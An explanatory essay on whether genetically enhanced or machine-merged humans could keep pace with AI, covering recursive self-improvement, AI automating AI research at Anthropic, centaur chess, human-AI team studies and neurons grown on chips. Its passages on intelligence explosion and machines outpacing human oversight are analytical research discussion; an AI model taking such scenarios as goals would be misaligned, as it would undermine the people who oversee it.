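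Nuclear physics offers a real example of how much cycle length alone can affect growth. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Yudkowsky explains that a small fraction of those neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and that the reaction needed them to grow. Its output therefore doubled every two minutes. Without that wait, the same multiplication factor would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Waiting for the late neutrons slowed the reactor much as waiting for children to grow up slows genetic enhancement. Yudkowsky offers the reactor only as a simple example of multiplication, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent and can't look for ways around an obstacle.

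The weakest assumption in the model is that *g* stays constant. If a machine's first cycle added 50%, the second 25%, and each later cycle half as much as the one before, its ability would never exceed 2.4 times the starting level. Shorter cycles would only bring it to that limit sooner. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". It could happen if the easy discoveries run out quickly and each further gain takes far more computing power than the last. Whether machines would outrun enhanced people therefore depends on how quickly, if at all, their gains shrink.

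### Measured progress and what drives it

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, but the horizon still doubled about every four months between the two models. The next readings are harder to use. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, and Anthropic quotes METR as saying this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

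Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the group's data insight of September 2026. The rise has been fast but steady. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the rise should eventually accelerate.

Most of the visible causes of this progress lie outside the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. A doubling of the time horizon therefore results from more chips, more people, better methods and some help from AI, rather than from one turn of the loop.

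### How much does AI help to build AI?

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in its R&D Automation Index. Epoch AI's automation scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

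According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the exercise. Still, if the grading stayed the same, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain by generous grading alone.

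The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If the tasks that Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and the rest took as long as before, the whole programme would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Help with the other tasks would increase that speedup, and time spent supervising would reduce it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

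Other signs of speed have the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The news site The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear, and that human review of the code has become the new bottleneck. In surveys, technical workers questioned by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's own staff reported gains of about four times with Mythos Preview.

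METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for reasoning as if the danger began with full automation, which overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before then.

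### A test for a loop that feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a condition that researchers could measure. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff, chips or other outside resources. In their model, research improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Greater efficiency gives more capable models, and those models add to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

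- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability;
- the points of capability gained from each proportional increase in efficiency.

Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured in points on Epoch's index. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

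Nobody has measured that number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain in engineers' speed over those 16 points comes to 9% per point. They think fourfold is very probably too high, and engineers' time is only one input to research. The gains in METR's survey would give 2 to 4% per point. By this estimate, the loop between AI and AI research is too weak to sustain its own acceleration.

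The average may not reflect a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of those points, it would amount to 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

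Several bottlenecks could limit the return. New algorithms may help only on larger computers, and more AI researchers may need more chips for their experiments. AI may also improve one part of the process and leave the rest unchanged. If two steps use equal amounts of computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that then slow down. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

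Even if the self-improvement loop is weak, AI could still outpace enhanced humans. A weak loop would mean that machines can't yet accelerate without more chips and people, but companies have been supplying more of both every year. Enhanced people would have to keep pace with AI progress from all sources, not just self-improvement. If investment and chip production stopped growing, progress would slow under a weak loop, and there would be more time to develop biological enhancements.

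### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson doubts on historical grounds that self-improving systems would pull far ahead of everyone else. In November 2008 he asked his blog's readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve those tools, keeps the results secret, and stops only when it can dominate most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange that followed. Hanson wrote that many sets of tools improve one another for a while, but the effect usually runs out quickly. He counted no more than three cases in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

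In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) discusses the closest real example he knew, Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to raise human intellectual ability. Engelbart's team built tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group overtake the world, this group had an excellent chance. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson observes that its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He thinks that visiting the future to see modern software would hardly have helped the team. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

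Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the most important part of the work. Most of the effort of writing goes into finding good ideas and arguments, which the brain does by processes people can't observe in themselves. Suppose someone expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but has overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into operating the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%, and almost none of it helps anyone invent a better word processor. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. A compiler that optimises its own code might become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't make it any better at finding further optimisations.

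He also argued that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was weak because most of the progress it relied on came from outside. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it relies on and buys in the rest as chips, electricity and other people's science, a 50% improvement in its own work yields only a 0.5% improvement overall. An AI that could do the thinking itself would make far more of that progress, because it could automate the labour of the thousands of engineers on whom Engelbart depended.

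The events of 2026 partly support both men. Anthropic's 30,000 agents could supply many of the small insights that Hanson thought only a large community could provide, and they help develop ideas as well as write code. But the companies that run such agents still buy chips and electricity from others, and people still review the code. Both facts fit Hanson's view that progress depends on a wide economy.

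Engelbart's example is discouraging for human enhancement on either account. He tried to improve people with better tools, and the gain was useful but modest. If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, a faster link to a computer would meet the same limit, because it would also leave the brain's hidden processes unchanged. Genetic changes, drugs and extra connections between brain regions could escape that limit because they act on those processes directly, but their results are also the slowest or least certain.

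### Can AI pull human enhancement along with it?

The most hopeful reply is that machine learning also speeds up genetics and brain science. How much this helps depends on how much of the work is research rather than waiting.

If strong germline methods are ten years away, the first children to benefit would start work as researchers in 31 to 36 years. If AI made developing the methods ten times faster, the wait would fall to 22 to 27 years. If AI finished developing them tomorrow, the wait would be 21 to 26 years, so an unlimited speed-up would save less than a third of the time. AI tutors might shorten the children's training somewhat. Even if AI time horizons grew at a tenth of their recent rate, they would double six times before the first of these children started work.

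Upgrading adults would not require waiting for a child to grow up. AI could design the edits, search for better ways to deliver them and predict side effects. Neurons would then need time to respond, and doctors would need to watch for harm, so each round would probably take months or years rather than decades. Faster rounds would not raise the modest limit that Benson-Tilsen expects for adult editing. AI could improve interfaces sooner, through better decoding software.

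Emulated people could in principle improve themselves as fast as any other software. In one chapter of the debate, *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky imagines the first usable emulations running at 10,000 times human speed on computers far beyond today's. In one hour they experience about a year, which they spend raising their speed to 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they experience ten years, enough to reach a million times human speed and start improving their own intelligence. Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe in this scenario, because he expects someone would build a dangerous AI on such computers first. He also notes that if emulations arrive while computers are slow, the first ones will gain no special advantage. On 2026 hardware, the steps that take hours in his story would take years.

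AI is also likely to speed up AI research before it speeds up biology. Cunningham and colleagues expect any rapid acceleration to begin in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields lag behind. Enhancing human intelligence is among the messiest, since a new genome can't be fully tested until the person who carries it has grown up. An AI that could do ten years of genetics research in one would probably be at least as good at AI research, and the companies that own it would have a strong commercial reason to use it there.

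### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhancing humans to building a cyborg horse to race a car. They accept that such a horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody would have built it before the racing car, or at around the same time, even by starting two to twenty years before the first mass-market car, Ford's Model T of 1908. Fitting a machine to a living animal is harder than building the machine alone. Yudkowsky's comparison of a bird with a 747 rests on the same idea, but the horse comparison also includes a claim about timing.

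They apply this to interfaces with the example of a person who can download experiences and control ten computers by thought. An AI could do the same ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound. Nearly any technology that improves the human half of a human-computer system is also available to a machine that isn't limited by a human half.

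The analogy illustrates the order of arrival but doesn't prove it. We know that cars outran horses, but the future of AI depends on returns that researchers have barely begun to measure. The analogy also compares only speed. A person might still contribute something to a faster machine, even though a horse contributes nothing to a car. And unlike horses, people are building the machines they would have to keep up with, so they could decide to build them more slowly.

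## What does the human part contribute when joined to a stronger machine?

A person joined to a faster machine may slow it down, because the machine has to wait whenever a step requires the person. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and the same arithmetic explained why a faster link to a computer saves a scientist so little time. Critics of merger apply this reasoning to the person as a whole.

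### Amdahl's law for a joint system

Suppose a machine takes over a share *p* of a person's work and does it *s* times faster, while the person does the rest at the old speed. As with the faster link, the whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the machine does 90% of the work 1,000 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. If it does 99%, the factor is about 91.

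| Work left to the person | Gain with a machine 1,000 times faster | Gain with a machine a million times faster | Time the 1,000-times machine spends waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 50% |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0% |

If a machine works *s* times as fast as a person, the person can do at most 1/(*s* − 1) of the work if the joint system is to run at least half as fast as the machine alone. In a project that would take someone a 2,000-hour working year, a person paired with a machine 1,000 times faster could do about two hours of the work. Each doubling of the machine's speed roughly halves that time.

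Having the person and the machine work at the same time doesn't help much. If the person reviews one piece while the machine produces the next, the job takes as long as the slower of the two needs, which is at least half the time they would take working in turn. A company can hire more reviewers, but someone who hopes to keep pace by merging with a machine has only their own brain to review with.

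The law is only about time, though. A machine working alone beats the joint system only if it can also do the person's step about as well as the person does. People have tested this longest in chess.

### Human-computer chess

Vinge's wish for tournaments open to teams of humans and computers came true in stages. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue the year before, played Veselin Topalov in León, each with a computer beside him. Freestyle chess followed, and anyone could enter with any combination of people and engines (programs that calculate chess moves). Players called the mixed teams centaurs.

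ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the big freestyle tournament of 2005. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in 300 games. Using three ordinary computers and four chess engines, they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster and his similarly strong partner, who also had computers.

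The chess supercomputer Hydra did better with human help. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that two versions of Hydra were eliminated before the final stage, and only the one with some human help came close to qualifying. A team running Hydra won the next event, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), explains that the human's main job was usually to decide which engine to trust when engines disagreed. The amateurs could therefore win without understanding chess better than grandmasters. Even in those years, the advantage over engines alone depended on how it was measured. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and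 about as many by unaided engines. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the later engine's choices, but they came out slightly behind when measured by the average size of their errors.

By 2014 the human contribution was small but still visible. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reports that centaurs led unaided engines by 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. That is a lead of about 40 rating points, but if the two sides were equal, chance would produce a split of wins at least this uneven about one time in ten. Centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games. Against a private engine on some of the strongest hardware in the event, they only broke even, with four wins each and 22 draws.

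Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought centaurs were better at choosing long-term plans, comparing engines and exploiting an opponent's known weaknesses. But they used up time on the clock, while an engine playing alone answered at once and calculated during its opponent's turn. Centaurs also made clerical mistakes. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result, including three with a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move. A centaur team still won, with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

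In 2017 an engine named Zor won a similar tournament, and the best centaur finished a close third. In Steamhammer and Ozymandias's *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a table that a player posted late in the event showed Zor half a point ahead of the leading centaur after 12 games.

Correspondence chess players may use engines and have 50 days for every ten moves, which gives people much more time to contribute. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ended in 2022, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) a 2017 game that he won with a new opening move that was "human inspired and computer confirmed". Engines based on neural networks then removed most such chances. He won the title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game he tried a plan too long for the engines to foresee. He needed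 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn, then saw that the next stage would exceed the limit of 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the game ended in a draw.

According to a forum post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in the final of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, only 4 of 120 had a winner.

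Frequent draws make the lesson from chess harder to apply elsewhere. When both sides play almost perfectly, no helper can turn a draw into a win, so people may have stopped mattering in chess because there is so little left to improve. Medicine and research have far more room for improvement. Supporters of merger can also take some encouragement from chess, because human-computer teams were still winning 17 years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. But software now does even the job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution describes a program that combines up to ten chess systems, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and switches to another when one gets stuck. It plays better than AlphaZero alone.

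### Experiments outside chess

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Combination compared with | Average *g* | 95% range |
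|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually performed better with AI's help, but when the AI was already stronger than the person, the combination usually performed worse than the AI alone. The last row matters most to anyone who hopes to keep pace with machines, because a combination that beats an unaided person can still fall behind an unaided machine.

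One study used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People scored 81% when identifying birds, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

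Their explanation leads to a condition that gets stricter as AI improves. Let the AI be right a share *a* of the time. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *d* of its right answers. The pair beats the AI alone only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *d* × *a*.

Suppose a person reviews an AI's answers and corrects half of its errors. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person improves the overall accuracy as long as they wrongly change no more than 18% of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to 0.5%, or about one in 200. A person may therefore have to become a much better judge just to remain useful, even if they have plenty of time.

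Results varied widely around these averages from one experiment to another. Where people and AI created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = +0.19), though with only 34 comparisons this could be chance. Only three experiments gave separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and they also showed a small gain that could be chance. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither side can do alone, where a combination would look best. AI has also improved so much since mid-2023 that the results are now an early baseline. The split by relative ability probably matters more today than the overall average, since AI has become the stronger side in more tasks.

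### Programming and research in 2026

Newer evidence from AI companies shows large gains for people but seldom covers AI working alone. The top of the range in METR's survey is a twofold gain. If the AI's share of someone's work already takes almost no time, a gain of that size means half of the original work still goes at human speed. A faster AI would then save almost no more time until people handed over more of the job. Anthropic's code review bottleneck looks like such a limit.

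People still took some part in all of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. This suggests they contribute something Anthropic can't yet get from machines, though the company may also keep them involved as a precaution.

The test of research decisions that Cunningham and colleagues cite comes closer to a direct comparison. Since Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, the human's choice was at least as good in up to 36% of cases. A pair that always picked the better choice would beat the AI alone. But someone would have to recognise the better choice before seeing the results, and people did this badly in the hotel-review experiment.

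### Goals, values, authority and hands

A supporter of merger can accept all of this and say that people should contribute something other than speed or accuracy, namely the choice of aims. Chess can't test how much a person adds by choosing the aim, because its rules already define winning. In most of life, people disagree about aims, and somebody has to choose one. This can take very little time and, as the discussion of bandwidth showed, very few bits. Someone who spends an hour choosing the goal of that 2,000-hour project stays within the two-hour allowance.

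But a goal rarely settles every later choice. A machine that designs a hospital will find trade-offs between cost, privacy and waiting times that nobody mentioned at the start. If it has to ask a person about each one, human work grows with the project and Amdahl's law applies again. If it decides for itself, it needs a good model of what the person would want. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, discuss proposals for an AI moral adviser that would work out what a person's stated values imply better than any human expert could. With a perfect adviser, the person's values would still shape the outcome, but the person's thinking would add nothing. Human judgement about values also fails if the person can't understand the options well enough to have a real preference among them.

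Legal authority can make a person necessary whether or not they improve the result. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis, for example, gives patients somebody to hold responsible. But if the AI is better at diagnosis, a doctor who often overrules it may do harm, and one who never overrules it does not improve the diagnosis. Legislators can also repeal the rule, and competition with places that have no such rule may put pressure on them to do so.

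People can also do physical work that software can't, such as working at a laboratory bench or repairing a broken cable. This contribution is valuable until robots can do the same work as cheaply, but a worker following a machine's instructions over the phone can make it just as well as one with an implant.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to expect human work to stay useful. David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817 to explain trade between countries, and it holds even when one side is better at everything.

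Suppose a machine can write 1,000 reports or test 100 samples in an hour, while a person can write one report or test one sample. In the time it takes to test a sample, the machine could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. If the person tests a sample, the machine can write ten more reports, so the person adds to total output despite being a hundred times slower at testing.

The value of a person's work depends on how scarce machines are. Suppose an hour of the person's work saves a hundredth of an hour of machine time. If a machine costs $2 an hour to run and firms can get as many as they want, the person's hour is worth two cents. If machines are so scarce that an hour of machine time sells for $10,000, the person's hour is worth $100. Comparative advantage guarantees that a useful division of labour exists, but not that it pays the person enough to live on. Hanson's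 economy of copied workers has the same problem.

The gain also disappears if handing over the work takes too long. The machine could test the sample itself in 36 seconds, so if explaining the task and checking the person's result takes longer than that, the firm does better without the person. If the machine can't continue until it has the result, it loses an hour to save 36 seconds. Comparative advantage therefore favours human work that runs separately from the machine's, which is almost the opposite of a merger. It is a reason to employ people, but not to give them a say in what the joint system decides.

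### Teams and mergers

In all the evidence above, the person and the machine remained separate, with the machine offering an answer and the person reading it and deciding what to do. Erler and Müller distinguish such tools from enhancements in the full sense, which change how someone's own mind or body functions. A calculator does the arithmetic for its user without making them better at mathematics. Nobody has joined a human mind to an AI closely enough to count as a merger, so there is no direct evidence of how one would perform.

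A merger might avoid some of the losses that teams suffer, because the person wouldn't have to use a mouse or read the machine's output. The brain might also learn how reliable each signal from the machine is, just as it learns to trust sight over hearing when judging where something is. That would help with the hardest part of the hotel-review task, knowing when to overrule the AI. But this learning would take long practice with clear feedback, and feedback is scarcest on problems that people can't solve themselves.

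A closer connection could also make it harder for the human to overrule the machine. A chess player can see that a move came from the engine and check it with another engine. Someone who experiences the machine's conclusion as their own thought has less reason to check it, and may be unable to tell where it came from.

Merging also would not remove the delay described by Amdahl's law. It would save the time spent on messages between brain and machine, but any thought that had to pass through living neurons would still be limited by their speed. The merged system could avoid the wait by sending less of its thinking through the brain, but the person would then contribute less of that thinking.

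## What would minds between the biological and the artificial look like?

A merged system that sent less and less of its thinking through living neurons would eventually stop being a person with a tool. It would be one of several kinds of mind that lie between the biological and the artificial, some of which don't start from a person at all. Four features separate them:

- what they are made of, such as living cells, chips or software;
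- where their organisation comes from, which could be one person's brain, brains in general or an engineer's design;
- how easily someone can change or copy them;
- where their goals come from.

These features can vary separately. An emulated person would have no living cells but would have a particular person's memories and goals. Human neurons in a dish are living human tissue, but they hold nobody's memories, and engineers decide what to train them to do. Knowing how biological a mind is therefore doesn't help us much in predicting whether it would want what people want.

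| Case | Made of | Source of its organisation | Changing and copying | Source of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an implant | Brain and electronics | One person's brain, plus engineering | Only the device is easy to change or copy | The person, perhaps influenced by the device |
| Brain with added living tissue | Neurons, some of them grown in a laboratory | One person's brain, plus new growth | Hard to change, impossible to copy | The person, unless the tissue alters them |
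| Neurons or organoids on a chip | Living cells and electrodes | Growth in a dish, then training | Easy to grow again, but a trained culture can't be copied | Feedback chosen by engineers |
| Partly replaced brain | Brain and artificial parts | One person's brain | Only the artificial parts can be copied | The person |
| Edited emulation | Software | One person's brain, then editing | Easy | The person, as altered by the edits |
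| Neuromorphic AI | Software or special chips | Principles copied from brains, then training | Easy | Designers and training |
| Group mind | Linked brains or emulations | Several people's brains | Easy only if the members are software | A mixture of the members' goals |

An organoid is a small three-dimensional cluster of tissue grown from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares adding organoids to a person's brain with adding a machine. It assumes that more tissue brings a greater risk of changing who the person is, and that only the person's own brain can give valid consent. Everything the brain and the machine exchange must pass through the brain, so a better machine doesn't increase how much the person can weigh up and agree to. Extra tissue does, because Kitamura counts it as part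 of the brain. Kitamura therefore favours combining the two, so that the machine supplies some of the capacity and the person needs less tissue.

Nobody has tested these assumptions, and they are in tension. If a large organoid turned its owner into someone else, it would be odd to count the organoid's part in a decision as the owner's consent.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine an artificial extension of the cortex that gradually takes over an ageing brain's work, until the person exists only in the artificial part. Before then, the person would be a partial upload, and engineers could copy some of their mental functions but not others. Replacing the cortex would not be enough for a full transfer, because a person also needs the regions beneath it. Sotala and Valpola mention early work on artificial versions of the cerebellum and the hippocampus, which helps to form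 long-term memories.

An edited emulation starts as a complete copy of a person and moves towards something new. According to *Superintelligence 27*, people might be better able to predict the behaviour of an emulation than that of an unfamiliar AI, but less so once the emulation had been modified. Preserving someone's values may also take a more exact copy than preserving their ability to do a job, so a firm that wanted cheap labour might settle for a less exact copy.

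### Neurons on a chip

Neurons on chips already exist. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system developed by the Australian company Cortical Labs with university researchers. The team grew single layers of cortical cells, about 800,000 from mouse embryos or up to a million from human stem cells, on a chip covered with tiny electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong.

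Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. Which electrode was used indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, gave further information about its position. Software moved the paddle up or down depending on which other areas of the culture were active. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered a brief, regular burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

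The design came from the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to keep their inputs predictable. If the theory applies to neurons in a dish, they should come to hit the ball, because hitting it spares them the random stimulation. Kagan and colleagues also suggest a simpler mechanism. Regular pulses may strengthen the connections that have just produced a hit, while random pulses may break up those that produced a miss. Firing patterns that lead to hits would then survive even if the culture had no aim.

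The main experiment covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. The researchers compared the average rally (the number of hits before a miss) in the first 5 minutes with that in the remaining 15. Rallies lengthened for mouse and human cells that received information about the ball, but not for chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise, or living cells that received no information. Human cells did worse than the empty chips at first and slightly better than mouse cells later.

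A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures received the usual stimulation, some received no stimulation, and for the rest the ball bounced back and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual stimulation improved significantly over time, so information about the ball was not enough by itself.

This is good evidence that neurons in a dish can adapt to feedback within minutes, though the main experiment's 239 sessions with living cells came from only 20 cultures. It is weak evidence of anything like a mind. The cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned from one session to the next. They also had several times as many neurons as a fruit fly, which can walk, feed and groom itself. Evolution has shaped the connections between a fly's neurons over millions of years, while neurons in a flat layer connect more or less as they happen to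 grow.

Cortical Labs now sells a successor, the CL1, and rents out access to its neurons over the internet. The machine costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). In early 2026 the company showed it playing Doom, a game about exploring a maze and shooting monsters. The demonstration used about 200,000 human neurons, a company figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*. Software turned the game's images into patterns of stimulation, and the neurons' firing made the character move or shoot.

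Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the neurons play better than a system that fires at random but still lose often. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientist, compares them to a beginner who has never seen a computer. In Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom*, the computer scientist Steve Furber says that nobody fully understands how the neurons play or how they know what is expected of them.

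It's also unclear how much of the playing the neurons do. A conventional program, the decoder, translates their firing into moves, and it learns too. Sean Cole, the independent developer who connected the game to the neurons, warned in his project notes that the decoder might start to play by itself. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times*, tested this with Cole's code. In 451 runs on one type of chip, the decoder passed a modest score in 27% of games with its normal input signal, 7% with random noise and 8% with no signal. The decoder needs a structured signal, but Buntz had no living neurons, so the test can't show that a culture supplies one, or that the culture learns anything instead of just passing information along. The same comparison on a living culture would come much closer to an answer.

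Kagan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that general intelligence built from living neurons might arrive before AGI because biology is so efficient. Four years later, the neurons played a game from 1993 at a beginner's level, while AI was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Living neurons may still be useful for testing drugs or for computing with little energy. They have a more basic drawback as a way for people to keep pace with AI, because no person takes part in what the neurons do, even though the cells are human.

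### The dispute over "sentience"

In everyday use, "sentience" usually means the ability to feel. Kagan and colleagues used the word in their paper's title but defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections would arguably meet that definition.

Thirty researchers objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They challenged the paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons can show "intelligent and sentient behavior" in a simulated game, and defended scientists' negative reaction to the paper.

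Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a modest, technical sense. Their field uses other everyday words in the same way. For example, the "surprise" of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, so an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits of surprise whether or not anyone feels surprised. They proposed that future papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard definitions. A glossary would help a paper's readers but do little for the much larger number of people who see only the title or a news story.

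The disagreement is mostly about the word, since neither side has presented evidence that the cells feel anything. Kagan told Scientific American that they show no signs of consciousness. In comments to the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the cells' behaviour simple circuit responses.

Some ethicists are more cautious. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue from the experimenters' own assumptions that DishBrain's design may risk creating artificial suffering. The training depends on repeatedly giving the cells stimulation that, according to the theory, they act to avoid. Avoidance doesn't prove suffering, because strengthening some connections and disrupting others could produce avoidance without any feeling. But it will become harder to tell whether the tissue suffers as it comes to resemble a brain. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*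 describes organoids whose electrical activity already looks similar to the brain waves doctors record from the scalp.

### How two brains could become one mind

Sotala and Valpola mainly discuss a different kind of intermediate mind, which they call a coalesced mind. Two or more brains would exchange signals directly until anything that one could consciously recall was available to the others. They give the example of an economist joined to a physicist. A link between an economic and a physical phenomenon might be visible only to someone who knows both subjects deeply. In conversation, the two would have to guess which parts of their knowledge were worth explaining, but a joined mind could notice the link itself.

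Sotala and Valpola model a link between two brains on the nerve fibres that join the two halves of an ordinary brain. When surgeons cut those fibres, each half behaves in some ways like a separate mind, with its own knowledge and attention. They infer that connecting two brains would produce one mind, and they think this would take at least millions of connections. Even one million would be about a thousand times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's first human implant. The inference is also a large step, because the halves of one brain develop together from before birth, unlike two adult brains.

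Another drawback of a direct link is that the two brains could probably think about only one thing at a time. Sotala and Valpola think brain tissue can probably support only one stream of conscious attention, since two would interfere with each other. Each brain would also lose access to the other's knowledge once they were disconnected.

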